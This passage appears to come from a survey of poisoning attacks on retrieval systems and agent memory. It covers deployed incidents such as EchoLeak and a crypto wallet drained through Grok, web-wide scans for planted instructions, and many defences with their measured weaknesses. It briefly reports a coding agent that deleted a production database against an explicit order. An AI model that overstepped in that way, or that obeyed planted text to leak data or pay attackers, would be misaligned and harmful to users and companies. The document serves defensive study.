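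Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. In MemoryDojo's single-field runs, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one later copy. With the adapted texts, the range was 37% to 63%. Records of which entries were derived from others could help an administrator find those copies. Without such records, the safest remedy is to restore the memory to its state before the attack or erase it, but either option also removes useful notes. *MemAudit* (2026) and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) propose more selective ways to find or repair poisoned entries.

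### How memory differs from an ordinary document store

A shared memory adds little to how long planted text lasts or how many people it can mislead, since a forged page in a company wiki also lasts until someone removes it and can mislead every employee whose assistant retrieves it. Text also doesn't automatically become more convincing once it is in memory. With MemoryDojo's original planted text, agents acted on the instruction in 21% to 25% of the sessions in which they first read it. When they later retrieved it from memory, the rate was 23% to 24% for four systems and 14% for Mem0.

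Memory makes false text harder to remove, since the agent's notes can outlast the page they came from. After visiting a page once, the agent can retrieve its text in unrelated tasks, and it may make further copies as it works. The attack is also harder to detect, because the agent saves the text in one session and acts on it in another, so a monitor that checks each session separately never covers the whole attack. Yang, He and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against three kinds of protective prompt.

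The experiments cover only short periods of use. MemoryDojo's longest sequence has 60 tasks, which an assistant handling ten sessions a day would complete in six working days. Torres and colleagues simulated a single week. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, the effect of the planted text faded over later sessions for four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks for Letta. Neither trend can safely be extended to a year, because a memory system may merge, summarise or discard entries many times in that time.

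Longer use also gives an agent more chances to save something false, and repeated searches give it more chances to retrieve it. If one session in 1,000 introduced a lasting false note, independently of the others, an agent would have a 6% chance of holding at least one after 60 sessions and a 63% chance after 1,000. At ten sessions a day, it would reach 1,000 after 100 days of use. By then it would also have many more genuine memories that could be retrieved instead of the false one. No experiment described here ran long enough to measure how these two effects balance.

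## Reports from deployed systems

Deployed agents run for longer than any of these experiments, with real mailboxes, payment accounts and permissions. Some public reports about them describe attacks that outsiders attempted. In others, researchers demonstrate a flaw in a live product so that its maker can fix it. A few use hypothetical scenarios to explain how an attack might work, without showing that any product is vulnerable.

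By late 2026, researchers had found thousands of planted instructions on the public web, but few reports confirmed that one had caused a loss. These reports can't show how often attacks succeed, because victims seldom know how many similar attempts failed. The known cases also aren't representative, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers concentrate on popular products.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

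Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider extract company data from Copilot by sending one email. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

The email contained a planted instruction. If an employee asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email, Copilot could follow the instruction and include confidential information in its answer, in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any internal documents it had retrieved.

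Four protections failed in the demonstration: a filter for planted instructions, the removal of external links, the browser's limits on outside content, and the citations showing employees which documents Copilot used. The filter missed the email because its text could pass for ordinary instructions to an employee. Torres and colleagues later found a similar weakness in the filters they tested on office assistants.

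Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source leads a model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. The danger came from putting an email, which anyone can send to an employee, in the same context as that employee's files, which Copilot is allowed to read.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. By Microsoft's own account, nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Aim didn't know of any victims either.

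EchoLeak shows that an outsider could get past the defences of a widely used product, which tests on a laboratory mailbox can't establish. It doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. Ravia says that an email about a single subject would have a fairly low chance of being retrieved, and that Copilot retrieved the demonstration email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a retrieval rate. The Enron mailbox experiment did measure retrieval, but for an attacker who knew each question in advance.

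### Attacks observed in the wild

The clearest financial loss came from a message sent straight to the agents. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a disguised message on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok. The case shows the risk of giving an agent authority over real money, but the attacker didn't need to plant a document in a store or wait for an agent to retrieve it.

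Two campaigns from 2026 are closer to corpus poisoning. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes both, which the company found on the public web. In the first, malicious sites imitated software documentation and were designed to rank highly when a coding agent searched for help. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. In the second, a malicious site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI models to treat it as the official site.

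Zscaler tested the payment scam and the imitation site on 26 models in an isolated environment. For the payment scam, each model ran an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For the imitation site, the models had to identify which addresses were trustworthy.

| What the model received | Models that accepted the fake DeBank site |
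|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other web pages, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model was fooled when it could compare the fake site with the real one, which fits the experiments on competing evidence. But GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it could consult other pages and evidently did not when it had none. If missing evidence alone explained the failures, the test without other pages should have been harder, so chance may have played a part. Zscaler reports how many models failed, not how often each failed across repeated runs.

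Zscaler concludes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the tests put no real money at risk. It didn't identify any agent paying outside the laboratory. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. The payment site also targeted human developers, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it. Zscaler's products now detect the threats, but this doesn't remove the sites.

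Legitimate businesses also try to influence agents. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* summarises a Microsoft investigation from February 2026 that found 50 attempts in 60 days to put lasting instructions into the memory of AI assistants. The attempts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including a security vendor. The companies used web page buttons that offered an AI summary. These were real attempts at the kind of manipulation that the memory experiments studied, but the count doesn't show how many assistants saved the instructions or later acted on them.

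Some attackers target the models used to detect attacks. Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for its customers, reports in *Adversarial deception* (2026) that in March it found scripts on its platform containing instructions meant to mislead its detection systems.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) covers a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The exchange has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. The use of an internal AI tool doesn't by itself make this a case of corpus poisoning, because thieves who control an employee's account can misuse such a tool without planting anything for it to retrieve.

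Some serious losses involve no attacker. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) mention a coding agent that deleted a production database despite an explicit order not to change anything. They find that most confirmed attacks on agents came through the software supply chain, such as connectors, packages and add-on marketplaces. In one campaign, users installed malicious add-ons hundreds of thousands of times and the attackers stole large sums. Most evidence that planted instructions can lead to harmful actions still came from laboratories and authorised security tests.

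### How common planted instructions are on the web

Researchers can count planted instructions on the web without relying on victims to report them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions and checked the 27,860 matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about these attacks.

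Researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. But agents don't choose pages at random, so a malicious page that ranks first for a particular software package may reach many of the agents that search for it.

Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Publicly editable pages accounted for little of what this search found, though they may be easy to poison, as Zhang and colleagues argued. Their true share could be higher, because Common Crawl omits most social media.

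Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search services that scan internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The table shows the purposes of the instructions, some of which had more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
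| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these instructions were therefore meant to keep AI systems away. Very few sought private data, but even a few can do serious damage if they reach an agent with access to customer records.

The researchers describe the instructions as long-lived. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction in that copy. But the sample includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out instructions that disappeared earlier. Of the 4,608 instructions embedded in ordinary page elements, about a third were gone by January 2026.

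Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 100 different planted instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to process the page |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
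| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML often shows that text is hidden from human readers, but converting the page to plain text removes this clue. Trials in which the model could not process the page explain little of the difference between HTML and plain text. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text.

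The 3.9% may be too low for instructions that reach a model. About 45% of the instructions in Common Crawl were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that plain text leaves out. If the 100 test cases included some of these, models given plain text couldn't have followed them. The models also had no tools, so the trials don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

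Google published a similar scan in April 2026, using several monthly editions of Common Crawl. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote websites and messages telling AI systems to stay away. The few attempts to steal data or destroy files were generally crude. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could represent a few extra pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint reported examples from live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

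Both scans searched for known phrases, so they would miss many disguised instructions. Khodayari and colleagues note that Palo Alto Networks had observed disguised instructions in its own internet data, and *Fooling AI Agents*, by the company's Unit 42 research team, describes them. A website can also show a planted instruction only to certain AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive.

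Planted claims are even harder to count. A page with a false hotel limit may contain no suspicious phrases, and a scanner could detect the error only by comparing it with the real limit. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the web contains deliberate falsehoods that could mislead an agent.

### Forcepoint's memory scenario

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by Forcepoint in August 2026, Faizan describes a scenario involving a travel assistant with long-term memory. The assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text recommending a fake booking service. It saves the recommendation, and a month later it recommends the service to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

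Faizan describes the accompanying demonstration as a concept, not a full attack. It is a short program that uses fixed text-matching rules, not a language model, to choose what to save and how to answer. It illustrates the sequence of events but can't show whether a real assistant would save the recommendation or repeat it. The experiments on agent memory are much better evidence on both questions. No user was harmed, and there was no flaw in a particular product to fix.

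The program also includes a simple defence that gives each memory a risk score. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed the memory and 25 for each of four warning signs, such as a web address or a word like "support", and rejects any memory that scores 50 or more. This rule rejects the fake service, but it would also reject an unconfirmed note of an airline's genuine support address, which would score at least 75. Such a rule could stop an assistant from using much of the information that makes its memory useful.

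TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* correctly calls Forcepoint's scenario a threat model. The month-long delay in that scenario was part of the hypothetical. The article also reports that similar attacks have worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is evidence about real products.

### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

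In their June 2026 review, known as AIRQ, Neelou and colleagues compared 100 commercial and openly available agents in ten classes. They scored each agent on how easily someone could compromise it (attack surface, *A*), how much damage could follow (blast radius, *B*), and its defence controls (*D*). Coding agents and computer agents, which can operate a whole desktop, had the two highest average scores for attack surface and blast radius and the two lowest for defence.

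Neelou and colleagues scored the agents without attacking them. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated AI system collected public documentation, vulnerability records and security research, and calculated the scores from them. People reviewed the results it flagged and approved the final list. The scores apply to each product's default settings, so they may overstate the risk for a company that has added its own restrictions.

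The review divides agents into four groups, using a threshold of 5 out of 10 for attack surface and 7 out of 15 for defence.

| | Attack surface below 5 | Attack surface of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of 7 or more | 33% | 11% |
| Defence below 7 | 16% | 40% |

The Help Net Security headline *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) is misleading, because 44% of the agents met the review's threshold for defence. The 11% figure leaves out the other 33% only because they had a smaller attack surface, which is hardly a security failure.

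The overall AIRQ score is also easy to misread. Its formula is:

$$\text{AIRQ}=B\times\frac{AD/7+5}{A+5}$$

Higher scores are supposed to be better. When *D* is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals the blast radius, *B*. At that level of defence, an agent with a blast radius of 8 would score 8, which Adversa AI labels minimal risk, and one with a blast radius of 3 would score 3, which it labels high risk. The agent that could do more damage gets the better score because the formula gives more capable agents higher scores. The three separate scores are more useful to a buyer who wants to know how much harm an agent could cause.

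Even those scores depend on how much the public knows about a product. Published vulnerabilities raise an agent's attack surface score, and a defence can't earn full marks unless outsiders can verify it. A product that researchers have studied may look more vulnerable than one that nobody has examined. Adversa AI, the security company behind the review, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Sergey (2026) says in *The AI risk quadrant for agents* that outside contributors and reviewers helped build the quadrant.

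Neelou and colleagues report that 98% of the agents they reviewed were able to read untrusted content, access private data and act on the outside world. They predict that a single hostile document could compromise almost any of these agents, but they didn't test this. In Zscaler's payment test, 22 of 26 models didn't pay, even though they had a payment tool and no spending limit.

An agent's ability to run tools explained 76% of the variation in blast radius, but this partly follows from the scoring method, because the blast radius score itself includes code execution, network access and the ability to deploy software. The result is more a sign that the scores are consistent with one another than evidence of a new cause of harm.

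Adversa AI warns that the ranking of the classes isn't robust, because adding one little-known agent to a small class can change that class's average. The report describes coding agents as the least defended class in one passage and computer agents as the least defended in another. Agents within a class also differ widely. Autonomous coding tools had an average attack surface of 8.1, compared with 5.6 for assistants that make suggestions to a programmer.

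These two classes are still plausibly among the most exposed. They can run commands and often have access to passwords and private files. In laboratory tests, poisoned repositories led coding agents to complete harmful actions. Neelou told Help Net Security that employees often adopt such agents themselves and so "usually bypass procurement gates", the checks a company makes before buying software.

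Assistants built into office software were among the best defended, mainly because they inherit that software's controls. But Neelou and colleagues found that the filters in these assistants typically check what the user types but not the retrieved documents. EchoLeak reached Microsoft 365 Copilot, one such assistant, through a retrieved email.

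## Defences: test results and formal guarantees

A company can defend an agent when a document enters the store, when the system retrieves it, when the model reads it and when the agent acts. In laboratory tests, the best filters have cut attack success rates from about 90% to below 10%. Most of those tests used single-shot question answering, and some defences that stopped a known attack failed once attackers adapted to them.

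### Seven defences against the same attacks

In RAG Security Bench, the source of many of the undefended results for single-shot RAG, Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences against all 13 attacks. The table below includes five of them. A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), InstructRAG prompts the model to analyse each document and explain how it reaches the answer, while AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which obtains separate answers from different documents and combines them. *TrustRAG* (2025) proposes removing suspiciously similar documents, then having the model resolve any remaining conflicts.

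The figures are attack success rates on the original Natural Questions corpus.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| CorruptRAG, first variant | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
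| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| AgentPoison | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference. Across all seven attacks that aimed for a false answer, RobustRAG kept the attack success rate between 0.23 and 0.31, and TrustRAG kept it between 0.03 and 0.06. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG worked well only against attacks that tried to make the system refuse to answer.

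A system can have a low ASR and still answer incorrectly. Under the same seven attacks, RobustRAG's accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.46, and more than a quarter of its responses gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's. TrustRAG's accuracy was around 0.70. Planted texts had filled most of the top five places, so few genuine documents remained after filtering, and many of TrustRAG's correct answers probably came from the model's training. That training covers Wikipedia topics but not a company's hotel limit for Zurich, so the same filter might leave the travel assistant with no answer.

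TrustRAG also lowers accuracy when the system retrieves no planted texts. In this test, the system never retrieved the texts planted by Phantom, the attack that aims to block questions containing a trigger phrase. Accuracy on these questions was 0.99 without a defence, 0.98 with InstructRAG, 0.95 with AstuteRAG, 0.84 with RobustRAG and 0.82 with TrustRAG.

These figures give a rough idea of when TrustRAG is worth using. Suppose that attackers target a share *a* of all questions with the rewritten CorruptRAG texts, against which TrustRAG raised accuracy from 0.04 to 0.70. The gain on those questions equals the loss on the others when:

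$$0.66a=0.17(1-a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx0.20$$

On this estimate, TrustRAG raises overall accuracy only if attackers target more than about a fifth of the questions. The estimate is uncertain because the two attacks used different questions. A false answer chosen by an attacker may also do more damage than an ordinary mistake, so a company might reasonably accept the loss of accuracy at a much lower rate of attack.

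### Errors that a defence prevents and errors that it introduces

A defence can also produce the attacker's answer in cases where the undefended system would have avoided it. To detect this, Dahal and Xiong compared four responses to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. If *P* is the share of questions for which the defence removes the attacker's answer and *J* is the share for which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is:

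$$N=P-J$$

With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others, a net reduction of zero. But any mention of the false answer counted as a success for the attacker. When the researchers read the 40 responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals and only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

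A language model then judged whether each response endorsed the false answer. With TrustRAG, endorsements fell from 35 to 11 in 100. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG endorsed the false answer seven times and a version of RobustRAG did so 20 times, although TrustRAG mentioned it slightly more often (46 times against 42). A test that only searches the text for the attacker's answer can therefore rank defences in the wrong order, and it penalises systems that openly discuss a conflict.

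### Checks when a document enters the store

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, given the words before each word. For a text of *n* words, it is:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Filters that flag text with high perplexity can catch garbled passages but miss fluent falsehoods written by a language model. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, cite a result from the original PoisonedRAG experiments. The probability that a planted text had higher perplexity than a genuine one was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the genuine texts usually looked more suspicious.

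Mohanty and colleagues combined three layers of defence. Their system screens each document as it enters the store, ranks retrieved documents partly by their estimated trustworthiness, and compares answers from three models made by different companies. Together, the layers cut the attack success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

The researchers then tested an attacker who designed documents to pass the entry check, and all 500 passed. The attack succeeded in 62% of trials with the full defence and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it. The later layers had added almost no protection, and the 1% result had depended on the entry check blocking the documents.

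The three models failed together because they all read the same documents. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%. The researchers had expected the later layers to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of those retrieved, but on Natural Questions the limit was about 21%. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't make their answers independent if the same poisoned documents mislead them all.

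Restricting who can write to a store doesn't depend on recognising false text. In Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' knowledge graph of code, for example, individual permissions would have limited who could change entries, and a reviewer could have compared each new entry with the code. A company can't control who writes to the public web, so an agent that searches the web needs protection at a later stage.

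### Filters on retrieved documents

Attackers often plant several texts per question, and those texts tend to resemble one another. TrustRAG therefore sorts the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two clusters and checks whether either is unusually dense. A single planted document has no near-copies, and the method is designed to keep a group that mixes one planted document with genuine ones. The false document then reaches the model, which has to deal with it.

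*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes RAGDefender, another filter that looks for groups of similar documents. With ten planted passages for every genuine one on Natural Questions, it had an ASR of 0.18, compared with 0.99 for an undefended system. In later tests, it was much less effective against one planted document among five.

Dahal and Xiong found the opposite weakness in detectors that look for unusual patterns in the scores of retrieved passages. One detector intercepted 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, but it intercepted none when there were five, presumably because no normal passage was left for comparison. A company can't know in advance how many documents an attacker will plant, so it has to test a filter with both small and large numbers.

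*GuardRAG* (2026) also judges the retrieved documents as a group, without training another model or making extra model calls. *ShieldRAG* (2026) warns that poisoned documents can be hard to detect by similarity in meaning. It proposes testing defences against a mixture of attacks, some aimed mainly at the retriever and others at the language model.

A filter can also look for text that matches the question too closely. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) had a small language model draft an answer from each retrieved passage. Their method, FilterRAG, then calculates:

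$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{occurrences of words similar to those in the question or draft answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

A passage with 50 different words and 15 such occurrences has a density of 0.30, above the default limit of 0.20, so FilterRAG removes it. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 3%. A second version, which adds other measurements and a trained classifier, lowered it to 2%. Accuracy was 75.6% with the first version and 81.1% with the second, compared with 83.1% for a clean system.

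These tests covered only PoisonedRAG, and the researchers planted exactly half the candidate passages. The limit also has to suit the corpus. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a limit of 0.1 gave an ASR of 5% but an accuracy of only 62.4%, while a limit of 0.5 gave an ASR of 54%. Short factual entries could be a particular problem. A line in Schedule C that lists only the Zurich hotel limit consists almost entirely of words from the question and its answer, so a density filter might remove the passage the travel assistant needs.

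*RAGuard* combines a retriever trained to rank synthetic false documents lower with a filter that removes each retrieved document in turn and measures how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change. The retriever alone reduced successful attacks but didn't stop them all. With 5% to 30% of the corpus poisoned, the measured attack success rate was zero in every configuration that used the filter. Checking five documents requires running the model six times per question.

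This filter could also discard the only genuine page on a subject, because removing that page changes the answer. In the experiment, however, the share of relevant documents among the top five stayed within 0.03 of its level with a clean corpus.

### Small edits to genuine documents

If someone changes Zurich's limit from 260 to 500 francs in the real Schedule C, a filter that checks only the text has almost nothing to detect. The page keeps its usual style, its other entries are correct and it contains no instructions.

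In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder such edits are to find. Their detection agent checks retrieved documents for commands, contradictions and unusual content, and checks whether the documents support the model's draft answer. The researchers altered 30% of the documents in two collections, one based on TruthfulQA and the other containing 40 rules for writing secure software.

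| Change to the document | Detected, TruthfulQA | Detected, secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| Added misleading qualifications | 20% | 0% |
| Replaced a name or number | 0% | 58% |

Each TruthfulQA test had only about 15 altered samples, so the 0% result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 20%. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The rates may also be too low, because some misses may have occurred when the system never retrieved the altered document.

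The agent detected 58% of the changed names and numbers in the secure-coding rules, but the reported figures imply that it gave 17 false warnings and only seven correct ones. Giri and colleagues suggest that changing a technical identifier made it inconsistent with other rules, which helped the agent to notice the edit. Changing a hotel limit that appears on only one page would create no such inconsistency.

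The agent combines its checks into a trust score, where *F* is how well the documents support the answer, *C* is how well they agree with one another and *P* is the estimated probability of poisoning:

$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

It flags a response if *T* is below 0.5. Even when poisoning is certain, the formula lowers the score by only 0.25, so a suspicious document could pass if everything else looked good. The researchers therefore reduced the whole score when *P* exceeded 0.7. For example, a *P* of 0.9 lowers a score of 0.59 to 0.43. On a mixture of all four changes, this adjustment raised detection from 13% to 40%.

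The score also depended on the answering model's writing style. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent classified 91% of the mixed TruthfulQA samples correctly. With Qwen 3.5 35B, whose answers were longer and more hedged, it classified 71% correctly. Trusting every document would have been correct for 85%, since most samples were clean. The checks took about 14.7 seconds per question and made the system about 17 times slower. Giri and colleagues conclude that detecting in-place edits requires outside knowledge. In the travel example, a record of changes to Schedule C would reveal the edit.

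### Keeping documents from influencing one another

In a language model, attention lets the representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. In ordinary RAG, tokens in one retrieved document can therefore draw on tokens in earlier documents. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) blocked attention between documents. The question and the answer can still draw on all the documents.

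The researchers placed the planted texts directly among the retrieved documents, so the rates below measure only what happens after retrieval. The results are for Llama 8B on Natural Questions.

| Planted documents among those retrieved | Standard attention | Sparse attention | RAGDefender | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
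| 3 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Sparse attention helped most against a single document. RAGDefender was weak in that case but did much better against two or three. Combining the two defences gave the lowest or joint-lowest ASR in every row, although accuracy was sometimes lower than with one defence alone.

With one planted document among five, sparse attention more than halved the attack success rate but raised accuracy only from 0.33 to 0.37. Many responses changed from the attacker's answer to a different wrong one. Sparse attention lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but brief further training restored it. The method requires control over the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service can't add it.

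Dekel and colleagues argue that standard attention lets a planted document distort how the model represents genuine ones. Such distortion can't explain the gain in their main single-document test, because the planted document came last and earlier documents can't draw on later text. Preventing the planted document from drawing on the genuine ones may also matter. Results were similar when the planted document appeared first or at a random position.

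### Separate answers and a vote

RobustRAG separates the documents more completely. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage, and the system returns the most common answer. A false passage can therefore change only one of the answers being counted, however persuasive it is.

Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for a Zurich limit of 260 francs, two for 180 and one for 240. An attacker who corrupts one passage can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

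| Corrupted passages | Votes for 260 francs | Votes for 180 francs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 260 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 260 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 260 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 180 |

Two corrupted passages can't change the result, but three can. In general, if the winner has *v*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *v*<sub>2</sub>, the result is safe from any *k* corrupted passages when:

$$v_1-v_2>2k$$

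This is a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within the stated limit can change the answer. It covers attackers who know exactly how the defence works, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attack will be strongest.

An attacker who can only add passages has less power, because new passages push out those at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages had voted for 260, 180 and 240. Three planted passages would replace them, leaving six votes for 260 and one for 180. Even if all three planted passages voted for 180, the result would be 6 to 4. But if the three lowest-ranked passages had all voted for 260, the result would again be 4 to 5.

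Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. Short written answers can have the same meaning but different wording, so one version of RobustRAG counts important words instead. Each separate answer can add at most one to any word's count. The model then writes the final answer from the words with high counts, without seeing the passages again.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often such a guarantee held when one of ten passages was corrupted. They used two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, on 100 questions from each dataset.

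| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed accuracy with one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78% to 81% | 69% to 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% to 71% | 31% to 38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53% to 62% | 26% to 36% |

The guaranteed accuracy is a minimum, and RobustRAG did better against actual attacks. With Mistral and word counting on RealtimeQA, 38% of short answers were guaranteed to be correct, but 72% were correct under both attacks tested. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

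Computing the certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, which a company has in a test but not when an employee asks a real question. The employee therefore can't tell from a guaranteed accuracy of 71% whether a particular answer is covered by the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds if half the passages are corrupt. When RAG Security Bench tested RobustRAG, planted texts filled most of the top five passages, which helps to explain RobustRAG's ASR of 0.23 to 0.31.

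Later methods are meant to improve on equal votes. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that rank highly or come from reliable sources, and its guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines information from many small subsets of the retrieved texts. In its default test, one of the eight retrieved texts is planted (20%, rounded down), which is again a small minority.

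### Why the guarantee weakens for agents

RobustRAG's certificate applies to the results of one search. It assumes the attacker can corrupt a few passages but can't change what the system searches for. But an agent's later queries depend on its earlier results, as Mishra and colleagues explain, so a planted passage can redirect the next search. Suppose the travel assistant's first search returns nine genuine passages and one that wrongly refers it to Schedule F. If the assistant searches for Schedule F, the attacker may have written every page it finds. All ten votes in the second search could then be for a false limit, and the certificate for the first search would offer no protection.

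As one remedy, Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing a complex question into simple ones and applying RobustRAG to each, though they leave this to future work. If a vote guarantees that the first answer is "Schedule C", the attacker can't redirect the second search. But every step needs its own guarantee. If each of three steps independently had a 71% chance of being certified, all three would be certified for only 36% of tasks. At the 38% rate for short answers, this would fall to about 5%.

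Separate answers also make it harder to combine evidence. One passage might exclude cities in Schedule C from the general limit, and another might give the limit for Zurich. Neither passage answers the employee's question alone, so most of the separate answers might be "I don't know" or 180 francs.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A company can also assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and so restrict what happens next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from the retrieved data. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from retrieved text but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks the data against security rules before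 every tool call.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but this design doesn't suit some requests. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a particular email requires, the plan can't be complete before the agent has read the email.

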